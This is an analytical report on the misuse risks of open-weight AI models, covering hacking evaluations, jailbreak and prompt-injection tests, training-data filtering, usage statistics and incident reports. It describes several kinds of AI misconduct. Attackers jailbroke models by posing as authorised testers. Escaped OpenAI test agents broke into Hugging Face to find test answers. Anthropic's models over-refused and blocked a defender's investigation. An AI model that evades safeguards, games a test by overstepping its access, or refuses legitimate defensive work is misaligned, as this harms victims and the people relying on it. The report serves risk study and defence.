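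In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically for security work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes the model as close to the American ones at finding and exploiting flaws. The timing fits AISI's estimate that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, which means an open model should match April's closed models between August and November. However, AISI had warned that its figures could not predict whether open models would repeat the April jump. The public evidence on GLM-5.3 is also weaker than that on K3, because it includes test scores that Z.ai published itself, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

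AISI also sees the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, doubts that defenders can use the time well. He argues that a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics within a week.

### Refusals and filters

In the joint test, K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks or from attacking the simulated network. The institutes had switched off the filters that American companies place around their models to measure the models' full ability. With those filters on, ordinary customers would have got much less help with such attacks from the American models.

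Whether GLM-5.2 refused a request depended on how testers worded it. CAISI gave it 30 requests that clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a refusal. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which require a working attack and mention no criminal purpose.

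SaferAI's evaluation sounds more alarming. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test with it. The two evaluations would be consistent if SaferAI's tasks, like those in ExploitBench, were technical problems that didn't mention a crime. In that case, GLM-5.2 would refuse only when users reveal a criminal purpose.

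That kind of refusal stops careless criminals at best. Strictness like Opus 4.7's also has a drawback, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the break-in it suffered.

GLM-5.2 answered CAISI's sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave useless advice would look as dangerous in this test as one that gave useful advice.

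Anyone who holds a model's weights can undo the refusals its developer trained into it. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals in place, so it treats the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Closed models have weak safeguards too, but their developers can keep improving them. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked on almost any request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. But jailbreaking has become much harder for some kinds of request. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compared two models released six months apart and found that jailbreaking one took 40 times as much expert effort as jailbreaking the other.

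Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, tracks both abilities and safeguards over time. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* explains that Concordia's monitor covers 15 leading developers from several countries and four areas of risk: hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Concordia's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving, and in August that the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold. Both could be true if abilities grew faster than safeguards, but Concordia also launched a new version of the monitor in July, which may account for some of the rise.

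Some safeguards protect the user from other people. An agent that reads a web page or email containing hidden instructions may follow them and, for example, send private files to a stranger. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. The model also resisted new, automatically generated attacks for longer than other open models did, though not for as long as closed American models.

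Other open models do much worse. The security start-up Gray Swan tests how often an agent gives in within 15 such attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's results from December 2026, which range from 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A small firm that hosts its own model may never look at such figures, and it has no provider to add protection later. But openness doesn't explain all the differences in Gray Swan's tests. Several open models were among the worst for cheating on tasks, but so were the closed Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

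### Biology and OpenAI's worst-case test

Biological weapons are harder to test for because nobody can run the full experiment, so researchers use partial measures. In one of AISI's studies, people with no scientific background wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used the best AI models of the time had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan compared with those who had only the internet. If one person in ten succeeded with the internet alone, that would mean about one in three with AI. This is close to a measure of marginal risk, but writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out in a laboratory.

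OpenAI made the best-known attempt to estimate, before release, the worst that an open model could do. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study of gpt-oss. They reasoned that testing the model as released would reveal little about the worst case, because attackers could change it. So they trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might.

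They then compared the altered model with closed and open ones. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model from April 2025 that was itself below the level at which the company requires stronger precautions. The open models included DeepSeek's updated R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, and on most of the biology tests at least one of them already came close to the altered model. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models but would not advance them much. OpenAI took this into account when it decided to publish the weights.

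The method was an improvement because it tested the model that an attacker might end up with, but OpenAI was judging its own product. The conclusion is also dated, because it depended on which other models were available in August 2025. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 matched the general ability of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released eight months after o3. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on biological tasks. A repeat of OpenAI's study with a current open model might well reach a different conclusion.

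### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

A developer can publish filters along with an open model. Mistral, for instance, has released Shieldstral, a small model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. Such filters help a company that wants to prevent misuse of its service, but a private user can leave them out.

Safeguards built into the weights can't give complete protection either, because enough further training on enough data can undo them in any model (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). The realistic aim is to make that so laborious that most people give up.

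One way to do this is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, as the Chinese framework also recommends. An attacker then has to find suitable material and train the model on it, because removing the model's refusals isn't enough.

*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tested this with biological threats. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on filtered text. To keep filtering costs down, they first searched for documents with suspicious terms and then had a small classifier examine only those. Finally, they attacked the finished models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

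The filtered models resisted this kind of attack well. The UK AI Security Institute reports that filtering was more than ten times as effective as defences that developers add after training, and did not significantly reduce performance. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. In separate work, Anthropic found that filtering reduced harmful abilities while preserving useful ones.

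The researchers found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool, as the Chinese drafters had feared. The filter also removed many harmless documents. A developer who wants an excellent biology model may not accept that loss, but filtering more narrowly may leave in too much dangerous material.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. A March 2026 review of the evidence by Casper and colleagues, who include researchers from *Deep Ignorance*, found that filtering can produce lasting safeguards when developers remove material on a whole field of science or engineering. It works less well for narrow scientific topics, or for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. It is unclear whether filtering could work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the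 same knowledge. A model that had never read about software flaws would be little use for fixing them, and developers want to sell models that are good at programming.

In OpenAI's worst-case study, Wallace and colleagues found one version of data filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues think the success of filtering may depend on how developers do it, but companies rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all reported looking into filtering without giving enough detail for others to judge the results.

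Larger models may be harder to protect. They learn more from each document, so the few dangerous ones that a filter misses could be enough to teach them something harmful, and nobody yet knows how thorough the filtering has to be. A model may also piece together a dangerous idea from harmless facts. The developer might discover either problem only after a long and expensive training run, and might then have to start again. Filtering also can't change the capable open models that people have already downloaded.

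### What the tests show about small models

Nearly all the hacking results above are for models that need a data centre or at least a large server. The results are good evidence about openness, but not direct evidence about the lightweight models in the Chinese regulators' argument.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, provides the most relevant comparison. It covers models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, and compares each model's dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry with and without its safeguards. The difference grew with model size. Removing the safeguards from a small model released less dangerous ability because the model had less to begin with.

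However, both model families date from 2024, and a small model from 2026 can do things that required a much larger one then. Small models still trail the largest open ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a September 2026 comparison by Mozilla in which the best open model for a single graphics processor scored 40 on a general index, 23 points below the top. The earlier estimates put such models six months to a year behind on general tests, and perhaps further behind in practical use.

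Nobody seems to have measured how far lightweight models lag behind the best closed models in hacking. If that lag is also about a year, a good lightweight model in December 2026 would hack roughly as well as the best closed models did in late 2025. AISI reported that those models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, and that the first model to solve any expert-level task had appeared earlier that year. A lightweight model with this level of skill would be useful to a beginner, but it would probably not be enough for a long attack like The Last Ones, where a small model's lack of knowledge and occasional mistakes matter more with every step.

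GLM-5.3 suggests how quickly this could change. Z.ai released it two months after GLM-5.2, with stronger hacking skills and less than half as many parameters. It still isn't a lightweight model, because its 320 billion parameters take up 160 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, five times the memory of the best gaming card. But if the parameter count halved a few more times without a loss of skill, a model this capable would fit on one card.

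The best evidence for a lasting safeguard also comes from small models. *Deep Ignorance* tested models small enough to run on a laptop and found that filtering their training data made them hard to retrain for harmful uses. Small models store less factual knowledge than large ones, so their developers would lose less by leaving out specialised biology. Access to web search would weaken this protection.

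## Observed use: who downloads and runs these models

Nobody keeps a register of who runs open-weight models, so researchers estimate use from download counts, from the traffic of companies that sell access to models, and from scans for servers that owners have left open to the internet. None of these methods can count the people who run a model offline at home. Downloads and open models' share of traffic have risen sharply since early 2025.

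### Downloads

Most people who want an open model get it from Hugging Face, which publishes download counts. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used these counts to follow about 1,500 language models from well-known developers. By March 2026 the models had 2.04 billion downloads in total, six times as many as a year earlier.

| Developer's home | Total downloads, March 2025 | Total downloads, March 2026 |
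|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million |

The table groups downloads by the country where each model's developer has its headquarters, not by where the people downloading the models live. Alibaba's Qwen models account for 942 million of the Chinese total. Some of the growth may come from the method, because Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from the data up to July 2025 but left later spikes in.

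Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about three quarters of the downloads. By May 2026, a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters had 207 million downloads and gpt-oss-20b had 68 million, while Kimi K2.5, one of the largest open models, had fewer than 12 million.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. It covers 851,000 models of every kind, including image generators and text classifiers. In the last year of the data, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads of new models and American developers for 15.8%. These shares are much lower than Lambert and Brand's because individuals and online groups, whom Lambert and Brand mostly leave out, accounted for 58% of these downloads.

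The average model downloaded in 2025 had 20.8 billion parameters, but the median had 406 million. Since 2023 the average had risen 25-fold and the median by a quarter. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a minority of users with powerful hardware moved to very large models while most people's computing power grew modestly. A model with 406 million parameters is far too small to do what worries regulators. Many models around this size do one narrow job inside other software, so a large part of the download total is weak evidence of the spread of capable AI.

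### Why a download is not a deployment

Hugging Face's public counter records a download whenever a computer requests a model's files, whether or not anyone then runs the model. DeepSeek's R1 had 24.8 million downloads by May 2026, but it needs a server with several data-centre chips, so the number of servers running it must be far smaller.

Many requests come from automatic tests. The tests for vLLM, a popular program for running models, download a tiny model from 2022 that hardly anyone uses for anything else. Testers prefer small models because they load quickly, so testing inflates the download counts of small models most. Longpre and colleagues reduce the problem by counting at most one download per user per day and, for most comparisons, ignoring models more than a year old. Lambert and Brand compare each model only with others of similar size.

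Download counts can also be too low. A company may download a model once, copy it to a hundred servers and use it for years. Some people get models from ModelScope, a Chinese platform that Hugging Face's figures don't cover.

The best sign of personal use in the download data is the popularity of groups that compress and repackage other developers' models. Two of them, lmstudio-community and mlx-community, prepare models for the desktop program LM Studio and for Apple computers. Together they accounted for 19% of downloads of new models in the last year of Longpre and colleagues' data. Few people would choose these versions unless they meant to run a model on their own machine.

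### Why buyers kept paying for closed models

OpenRouter, the marketplace that passes customers' requests on to hosting companies, offers both open and closed models and records how many tokens each one handles. This makes it one of the few places where outsiders can compare demand for open and closed models. *State of AI* (2026) used 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter to study what people do with language models.

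*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) examines OpenRouter's daily records from May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and earned 96% of the revenue, although they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. Customers often chose a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on standard tests. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 75% on the science test GPQA and cost $0.18 per million tokens, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which scored 67% and cost $2.00, was used far more.

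To see whether price and quality could explain this, the researchers fitted the following equation to one month's data:

log(tokens used) = a + b × log(price) + c × test scores + d × openness

Here d measures, on a log scale, the difference in use between an open model and a closed one with the same price and test scores. Estimates of d ranged from about −1.0 to −2.1, which means open models had 63% to 88% less use than comparable closed ones (e^−1.0 is 0.37 and e^−2.1 is 0.12). When the equation let the effect of test scores differ between open and closed models, the estimates were still negative but not statistically significant.

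Nagle and Yue then calculated that spending on OpenRouter would fall by about 70% if every customer of a closed model switched to a better and cheaper open one where one existed. The same reduction across the whole market, which they estimate at $35.1 billion in 2025, would save $24.8 billion a year. This is a large extrapolation, because OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market.

Nagle and Yue suggest that the cost of switching, trust in familiar brands and reluctance to use foreign models may keep customers with closed models, but their data can't separate these causes. The closed models may also have been better at the customers' work. Nagle and Yue relied on public tests, on which open models do comparatively well, and Lambert argues in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that such tests seem to miss many of the closed models' most impressive gains. At SemiAnalysis,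 Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests the analysts had chosen themselves, but Cloutier and colleagues write that the company still prefers Fable for daily work, partly because of the tools Anthropic has built around it. If many customers have had the same experience, the $24.8 billion largely paid for something they wanted.

### The change in 2026

A year later, most of OpenRouter's traffic went to open models. The venture capitalist Tunguz put their share at 69% in June 2026. Marchandon's *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills* reports 72% for September, citing the consulting firm Capgemini. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a similar routing service, and Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* gives that service's figures for June.

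| Service and period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May–September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| OpenRouter, June 2026 | 69% | – |
| OpenRouter, September 2026 | 72% | 27% |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |

Low prices alone can't explain the rise on OpenRouter. Open models were 87% cheaper per token than closed ones in the summer of 2025, and Capgemini found the same discount in 2026, while their share more than tripled. Better models are a more likely cause. Tunguz found that demand for open models jumps when developers launch new ones and then stays at the higher level. Cloutier and colleagues think that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. These tasks also use many tokens, so the discount saves more money.

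OpenRouter's customers are not typical, however. They chose a service that makes switching models easy, and a large company that uses only Claude has little reason to go through it. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data because the service has a limited range of models and users and attracts demand for models that are hard to get elsewhere. Vercel's figure for the same month was much lower, which shows how much the result depends on which service's customers are counted. Anthropic's models alone accounted for 61% of spending on Vercel.

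### Firms that switched

Surveys of companies give mixed results, partly because they measure different things. McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI* found in 2025 that 63% of respondents' organisations used an open-source AI model. That year, according to Computer Weekly, three quarters of the executives in a Capgemini survey preferred proprietary models, which the report linked to support and security. Both can be true, since a company that runs one small open model and buys everything else from OpenAI would count towards both figures.

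Capgemini's survey of November 2026 covered 500 executives at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Nearly six in ten planned to use more open-weight models over the next year. About as many had spent well over their AI budgets, by 24% on average. Half said they would keep closed models for tasks complex enough to justify the price. These are intentions, and Capgemini earns money by helping companies install AI, but some large firms have already acted. The German software company SAP, for instance, has put cheaper open-weight models into its internal consulting assistant, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*

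The British digital bank Revolut has published more detail than most about running an open-weight model. It has about 2,000 engineers, some of whom had been spending $1,000 to $10,000 a month on AI coding tools. In April 2026 the bank began running Z.ai's GLM-5.1 itself, and later moved to GLM-5.3. TechRadar's *'We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI'* reports that the bank's coding costs fell by as much as 90%, to around $0.30 per million tokens, and that the model runs on 56 Nvidia B200 data-centre chips.

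Digitalic's *Revolut molla Claude per un'AI cinese installata in casa* cites an analysis that found the 90% figure leaves out cloud services, staff and monitoring. Revolut has not made clear whether it owns or rents the chips. If they cost $5 an hour each, about twice the rental price of the older H100, the bill would be roughly $200,000 a month, or $100 per engineer. A large saving is plausible if the average engineer used to spend close to $1,000, but Revolut has given only the range of spending for its heavy users.

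Revolut had reasons besides cost to run GLM on its own servers. The bank's code stays on machines it controls, and its engineers no longer have to ration their use of the model. Digitalic points out that in June 2026 a US government decision cut off access to Anthropic's most advanced models for almost three weeks. Nobody can switch off a model on Revolut's own servers in that way. GLM handles only text, so the bank still sends work with images to closed models.

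Revolut is a good example of self-hosting but not of lightweight AI. Its model needs about 380 gigabytes of memory just to load, and a private individual could not afford the hardware.

### Servers left open to the internet

The most direct evidence that people run small models themselves comes from servers they have set up carelessly. Ollama is a free program that downloads and runs open-weight models. Normally only the computer it is installed on can reach it, but changing one setting can open it to the internet, often without a password. Anyone who finds the address can use the model at the owner's expense.

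SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, published *Silent Brothers* after scanning for Ollama servers for 293 days with Censys, which maps devices on the internet. They found 175,108 servers in 130 countries and recorded which models each one offered. China had a little over 30% of the servers, according to The Hacker News (2026), and the United States, Germany, France and South Korea were among the other leading countries.

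Far fewer servers were running at any one time. The scan detected 36% of the servers only once, and about 23,000 servers accounted for three quarters of all sightings. A home computer whose internet address changes may also be counted as several servers. But the scan could not detect Ollama servers whose owners had kept the safe setting, or models running in other programs, so the number of people who host their own models is probably much higher.

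The servers mostly ran lightweight models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of servers, and smaller models were almost as common. Most of the models (72%) were compressed to 4 bits per weight, as expected on ordinary graphics cards. About a quarter of the servers offered a reasoning model. The most popular families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2. All three were more than a year old by the end of the scan, which means many owners were not using the best small models available.

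SentinelLABS also found that 48% of the servers reported support for tools, which let a model run code or operate other software. A stranger who reaches a model with working tools might be able to read the owner's files through it. The figure probably overstates this danger, because Ollama lists tool support for any model capable of using tools, even if the server's owner has never connected any. At least 201 servers had standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safety training. The true number is likely higher, since the scanners could read only the instructions that servers exposed.

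NewMaxx (2026) reports a later, higher estimate from the security company Cyera, which put the number of exposed Ollama servers at roughly 300,000 in May 2026. The increase may reflect real growth or just a different way of counting.

### Why no provider can step in

A model on an Ollama server, like any self-hosted model, runs without an account that a provider could close. The model's developer has no list of who copied the file, and Ollama's makers supply the software but do not run the server. An internet provider can match an IP address to a household, but it usually can't tell that a language model is running there, and it has no contract covering how the household uses one.

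Even warning the owners is difficult. SentinelLABS could not identify the network type or the owners of 16% to 19% of the servers. Roughly a third were with large cloud companies, which can contact a customer or shut down a machine. About another third were on home and telecom networks, where often nobody can do either.

A rented machine falls between a commercial host and the user's own computer:

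| Where the model runs | Who can read the requests | Who can cut off the user |
|---|---|---|
| With a company that sells access to it | The hosting company | The hosting company |
| On a machine the user rents | Normally only the user | The cloud company |
| On the user's own machine | Only the user | Nobody |

The user may be an organisation with its own controls. Revolut, for example, can log what its engineers ask, and as a bank it answers to regulators. Some organisations also combine self-hosting with a commercial host. Nebius' *Revolut on the Inference Frontier* describes how the bank's financial-crime team tried open models on Nebius' hosted service.

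### Hosted or self-hosted: which is larger?

Nobody has measured the split, but a rough estimate is possible. Fireworks, one of the larger hosting companies, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Most of these were probably text that agents reread. If the models wrote only one token in twenty, they would still have written more than 2 trillion a day. All 175,000 servers in the SentinelLABS scan would together produce less than 0.8 trillion a day even if they wrote 50 tokens a second around the clock, and most of them ran only part of the time.

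Companies that host their own models add more. If Revolut's bill were $200,000 a month at $0.30 per million tokens, it would be processing about 22 billion tokens a day. It would take about 1,800 companies like Revolut to match the volume Fireworks handles, and Fireworks has many competitors. Private use inside Chinese companies is a large unknown. On this evidence, commercial hosts probably handle most of the text that open models process, at least outside China.

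Counting operators leads to the opposite conclusion. OpenRouter connects to about 60 hosting companies, while the scan found tens of thousands of persistent self-hosted servers among exposed servers alone. The number of people nobody can monitor may matter more for misuse than the amount of text they generate, because one person can do serious harm with very few tokens.

Commercial hosting also gives weaker control over an open model than over a closed one. In 2025, OpenRouter customers could get GPT-5 only from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, but DeepSeek-V3 from 16 companies. Each company decides how closely to monitor its customers, and someone who loses an account with one can try another.

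## Incident reports: misuse with self-hosted models

Criminals and government hackers already use both open and closed AI models. For a case to support the worry about cheap open models, the model should have had open weights, been small enough for ordinary hardware and run on the offender's own machine. The offender also should not have been able to do as much harm with a closed model or without AI. Few publicly known cases meet all these conditions, and the clearest ones involve image generators, not language models.

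### Malware that used small open models

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported on LAMEHUG, malware that attackers had emailed to government authorities. The Hacker News (2025) explains that the malware sent task descriptions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba, and ran the commands the model returned. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hackers' methods, links the malware to APT28, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

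The model has 32 billion parameters, so it would fit on one good graphics card, but the attackers didn't run it themselves. LAMEHUG sent its requests to the online service of Hugging Face, which could in principle have noticed and refused them. The attackers could hardly have run the model on their victims' computers, because its compressed weights alone take up 16 GB. They could have rented a server, and it isn't clear why they didn't.

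The model also probably didn't add much. It wrote short commands for collecting documents and system information, which a competent programmer could have written in advance. Newly generated commands may be harder for antivirus software to recognise, but a closed model could write those too.

A month later the security company ESET announced what it believed was the first AI-powered ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. ITPro's *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first ‘AI-powered’ ransomware* reports that the program, PromptLock, ran gpt-oss-20b locally through Ollama. OpenAI had released the model weeks earlier. This looked like what regulators feared, a criminal using a small open model with no provider involved.

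But two days later ESET learned that PromptLock was a prototype built by Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University, and colleagues, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. They had built it to show that language models could carry out a complete attack for someone who can't program. The prototype is some evidence that such attacks are possible, but not that criminals are carrying them out. It still appears in a public database of AI incidents and hazards, where OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) notes that it has caused no actual harm. A simple count of the database's entries would therefore include PromptLock alongside real attacks.

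### Child-abuse imagery made on home computers

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) contains the strongest evidence that self-hosting matters. The foundation is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery and works to have it removed. Its analysts call open image models, which offenders run on their own computers, the "tool of choice" for making such material with AI.

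Offenders fine-tune these models to produce images of particular children, which requires only an ordinary home computer. The resulting files are small, work offline and are easy to share. In December 2025, analysts found 202 of these customised models on one dark-web forum, some trained on pictures of known abuse victims.

Offenders choose self-hosting deliberately. On some forums they warn each other against cloud services because a company might keep records that identify them, and some forums ban members who use such services for this purpose. Unlike LAMEHUG's developers, these offenders would lose important protection against being identified if they had to rely on a hosted model.

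Even here, some of the harm does not depend on self-hosting. The charity also finds AI-generated abuse imagery on chatbot websites and warns about "nudify" apps, which need no technical skill. The imagery comes from image generators, a different technology from the small reasoning models that worried the Chinese regulators. The charity has tracked misuse of image generators since early 2023, two years before DeepSeek released R1.

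The charity's growth figures vary greatly by measure. Its analysts identified 8,029 criminal AI-generated images and videos in 2025, up around 15% from about 7,000 the year before. Over the same period, reports containing such material rose from 193 to 491, and videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* suggests that new open video models may have contributed to the increase in videos, but adds that the total also depends on where analysts search and what the public reports.

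Skill also matters. Offenders can make this material without much expertise, but the analysts say many of the images they see come from people with powerful hardware who may have spent months learning the methods.

### Hacking campaigns in 2026

On 30 July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a hacker in China who had set up an AI agent to choose and attack targets without further instructions. The agent used DeepSeek, whose models have open weights, but the hacker accessed the model through DeepSeek's own online service rather than self-hosting it. DeepSeek's main models are also much too large to run on a single graphics card.

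Every autonomous attack that Unit 42 could reconstruct failed because the targets' settings blocked it. The hacker did steal data from three organisations and run commands on 11 other systems, but this confirmed harm came from manual work with conventional tools and did not depend on the agent.

The hacker had also tried Western models. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account probably linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks controls like these led the hacker to choose DeepSeek as the most permissive option. This supports the concern that people refused by one provider will find another model, though in this case the hacker used DeepSeek through a provider that could also have closed the account.

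A more damaging attack hit the Taiwanese government in early July. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that AI agents took control of 85 accounts in four days and copied more than 2,564 personnel records. The attackers used two open-source agent frameworks, programs that let a model plan and use tools. One was Hermes Agent, which the hacker in China had also used.

Tenable, a security company, does not name the model. The use of an open-source framework doesn't show that the weights were open, because such frameworks can usually work with closed models too. The agents got around the model's safeguards by describing the attack as an authorised test, which suggests the safeguards were still in place. That would be true of a model on a hosted service, but also of a self-hosted model whose owner had never removed them. Tenable also does not name the model in its account of JADEPUFFER,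 an extortion campaign in which an agent corrected a failed step within 31 seconds.

In November, Unit 42 reported that attackers had used another open-source framework, Cairn, to break into semiconductor, defence and civil-society organisations autonomously. The report lists DeepSeek among its topics. These attacks succeeded, unlike those by the earlier hacker's agent, but this does not show that self-hosting was the reason.

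Companies that watch criminal forums see a move towards self-hosted models. SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* describes a clear rise in criminals' interest in local open models, which give providers less information and have fewer safeguards. The researchers had seen no fundamentally new type of attack as a result. Flashpoint also reports that criminals are shifting to private, local AI systems. Both companies sell protection against such threats, and interest on a forum is weaker evidence of misuse than an attack.

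### Misuse of closed models

The best-documented attacks with AI used closed models. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign. It disclosed the campaign two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, a Chinese state-sponsored group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The hackers got past the safeguards of Anthropic's model, Claude, by posing as a security firm testing defences, and Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work on its own.

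Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic connects to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and copied more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. In separate cases, extortionists stole over a terabyte of data from a technology company. For about three weeks, one of them used an AI access key stolen from a victim, so the requests arrived under someone else's name.

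Closed access did not prevent these crimes, since much of the theft had already happened when Anthropic stepped in. But Anthropic could see what the attackers were asking for, cut off their access, improve its safeguards and share what it had learned with the authorities. No provider could have done this with a self-hosted model. A determined group can switch to another model after its account is banned, but the ban at least delays the group and may expose it.

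A provider that monitors its models can also miss misuse or act too late. Lawfare describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. The details became public because someone gave OALABS Research, a malware research group, a copy of the hacker's files from a machine used to launch the attacks.

### The Hugging Face breach

Escaped OpenAI agents, not criminals, carried out the most widely discussed AI attack of 2026, a break-in at Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents entered through a malicious dataset in July, stole passwords and other credentials, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

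When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it did not know which model the agents had used, and considered both a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed and an unrestricted open one. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified the models as its own. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, they included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased successor, which OpenAI was running with reduced refusals to test their hacking ability. The models had broken in to look for the test's answers.

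The attack involved closed models under their developer's control. OpenAI later concluded in its technical report that the safeguards on its public services would have detected the activity, but it was not using those safeguards in the test. The victim's logs alone had not been enough to tell whether the attacker was using an open or a closed model, which is a problem for anyone counting the two separately.

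Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, for its investigation after hosted models blocked the work. Its staff had to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions, some of them decoys. Fortune (2026) reported that the hosted models were Anthropic's. Their safeguards did not distinguish between analyzing an exploit and using one, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

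Running GLM-5.2 in-house also kept the logs, which contained stolen credentials, inside the company. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to test a suitable model before they need it, but says it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

This is good evidence that an open model can help a victim, but weaker evidence that a lightweight one can. GLM-5.2 needs far more memory than a single graphics card has. A reader of the disclosure asked whether the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6 would be enough for a victim with less hardware. The reply recommended running GLM-5.2 on four small machines instead and did not answer the question. Most firms that suffer a break-in also lack engineers like Hugging Face's.

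### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

The breach quickly became part of the political argument over open weights. The joint industry letter of July 2026, which had 77 signatories within days, argued that open models give defenders the same class of tools that attackers already have. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face head Clem Delangue said that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated.

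Delangue's argument works best where defenders can share the result, as they can with software fixes. In the Hugging Face investigation, however, GLM-5.2 only helped one company understand an attack that had already succeeded, and the next victim will have to do most of that work again.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that open weights widen access and competition but rejected the claim that they reliably favour defenders. He proposed safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it sells closed models and its safeguards had just obstructed a defender. Hugging Face and Nvidia also have an interest in the arguments they make.

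Another Anthropic executive, Guillaume Princen, said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition." According to Cybernews, Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation replied that people can fix the flaws they can see. That is a good answer for a company worried about weaknesses in its own AI system, but it doesn't address a criminal who downloads a model and uses it to attack someone else.

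Palo Alto Networks shows how mixed the evidence is. It signed the July letter, and in August its researchers warned that AI had shifted the balance of power from defenders to attackers, according to CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*. The two positions are compatible because the warning concerned AI in general, including commercial tools, and a company can think attackers are ahead while wanting defenders to have open models.

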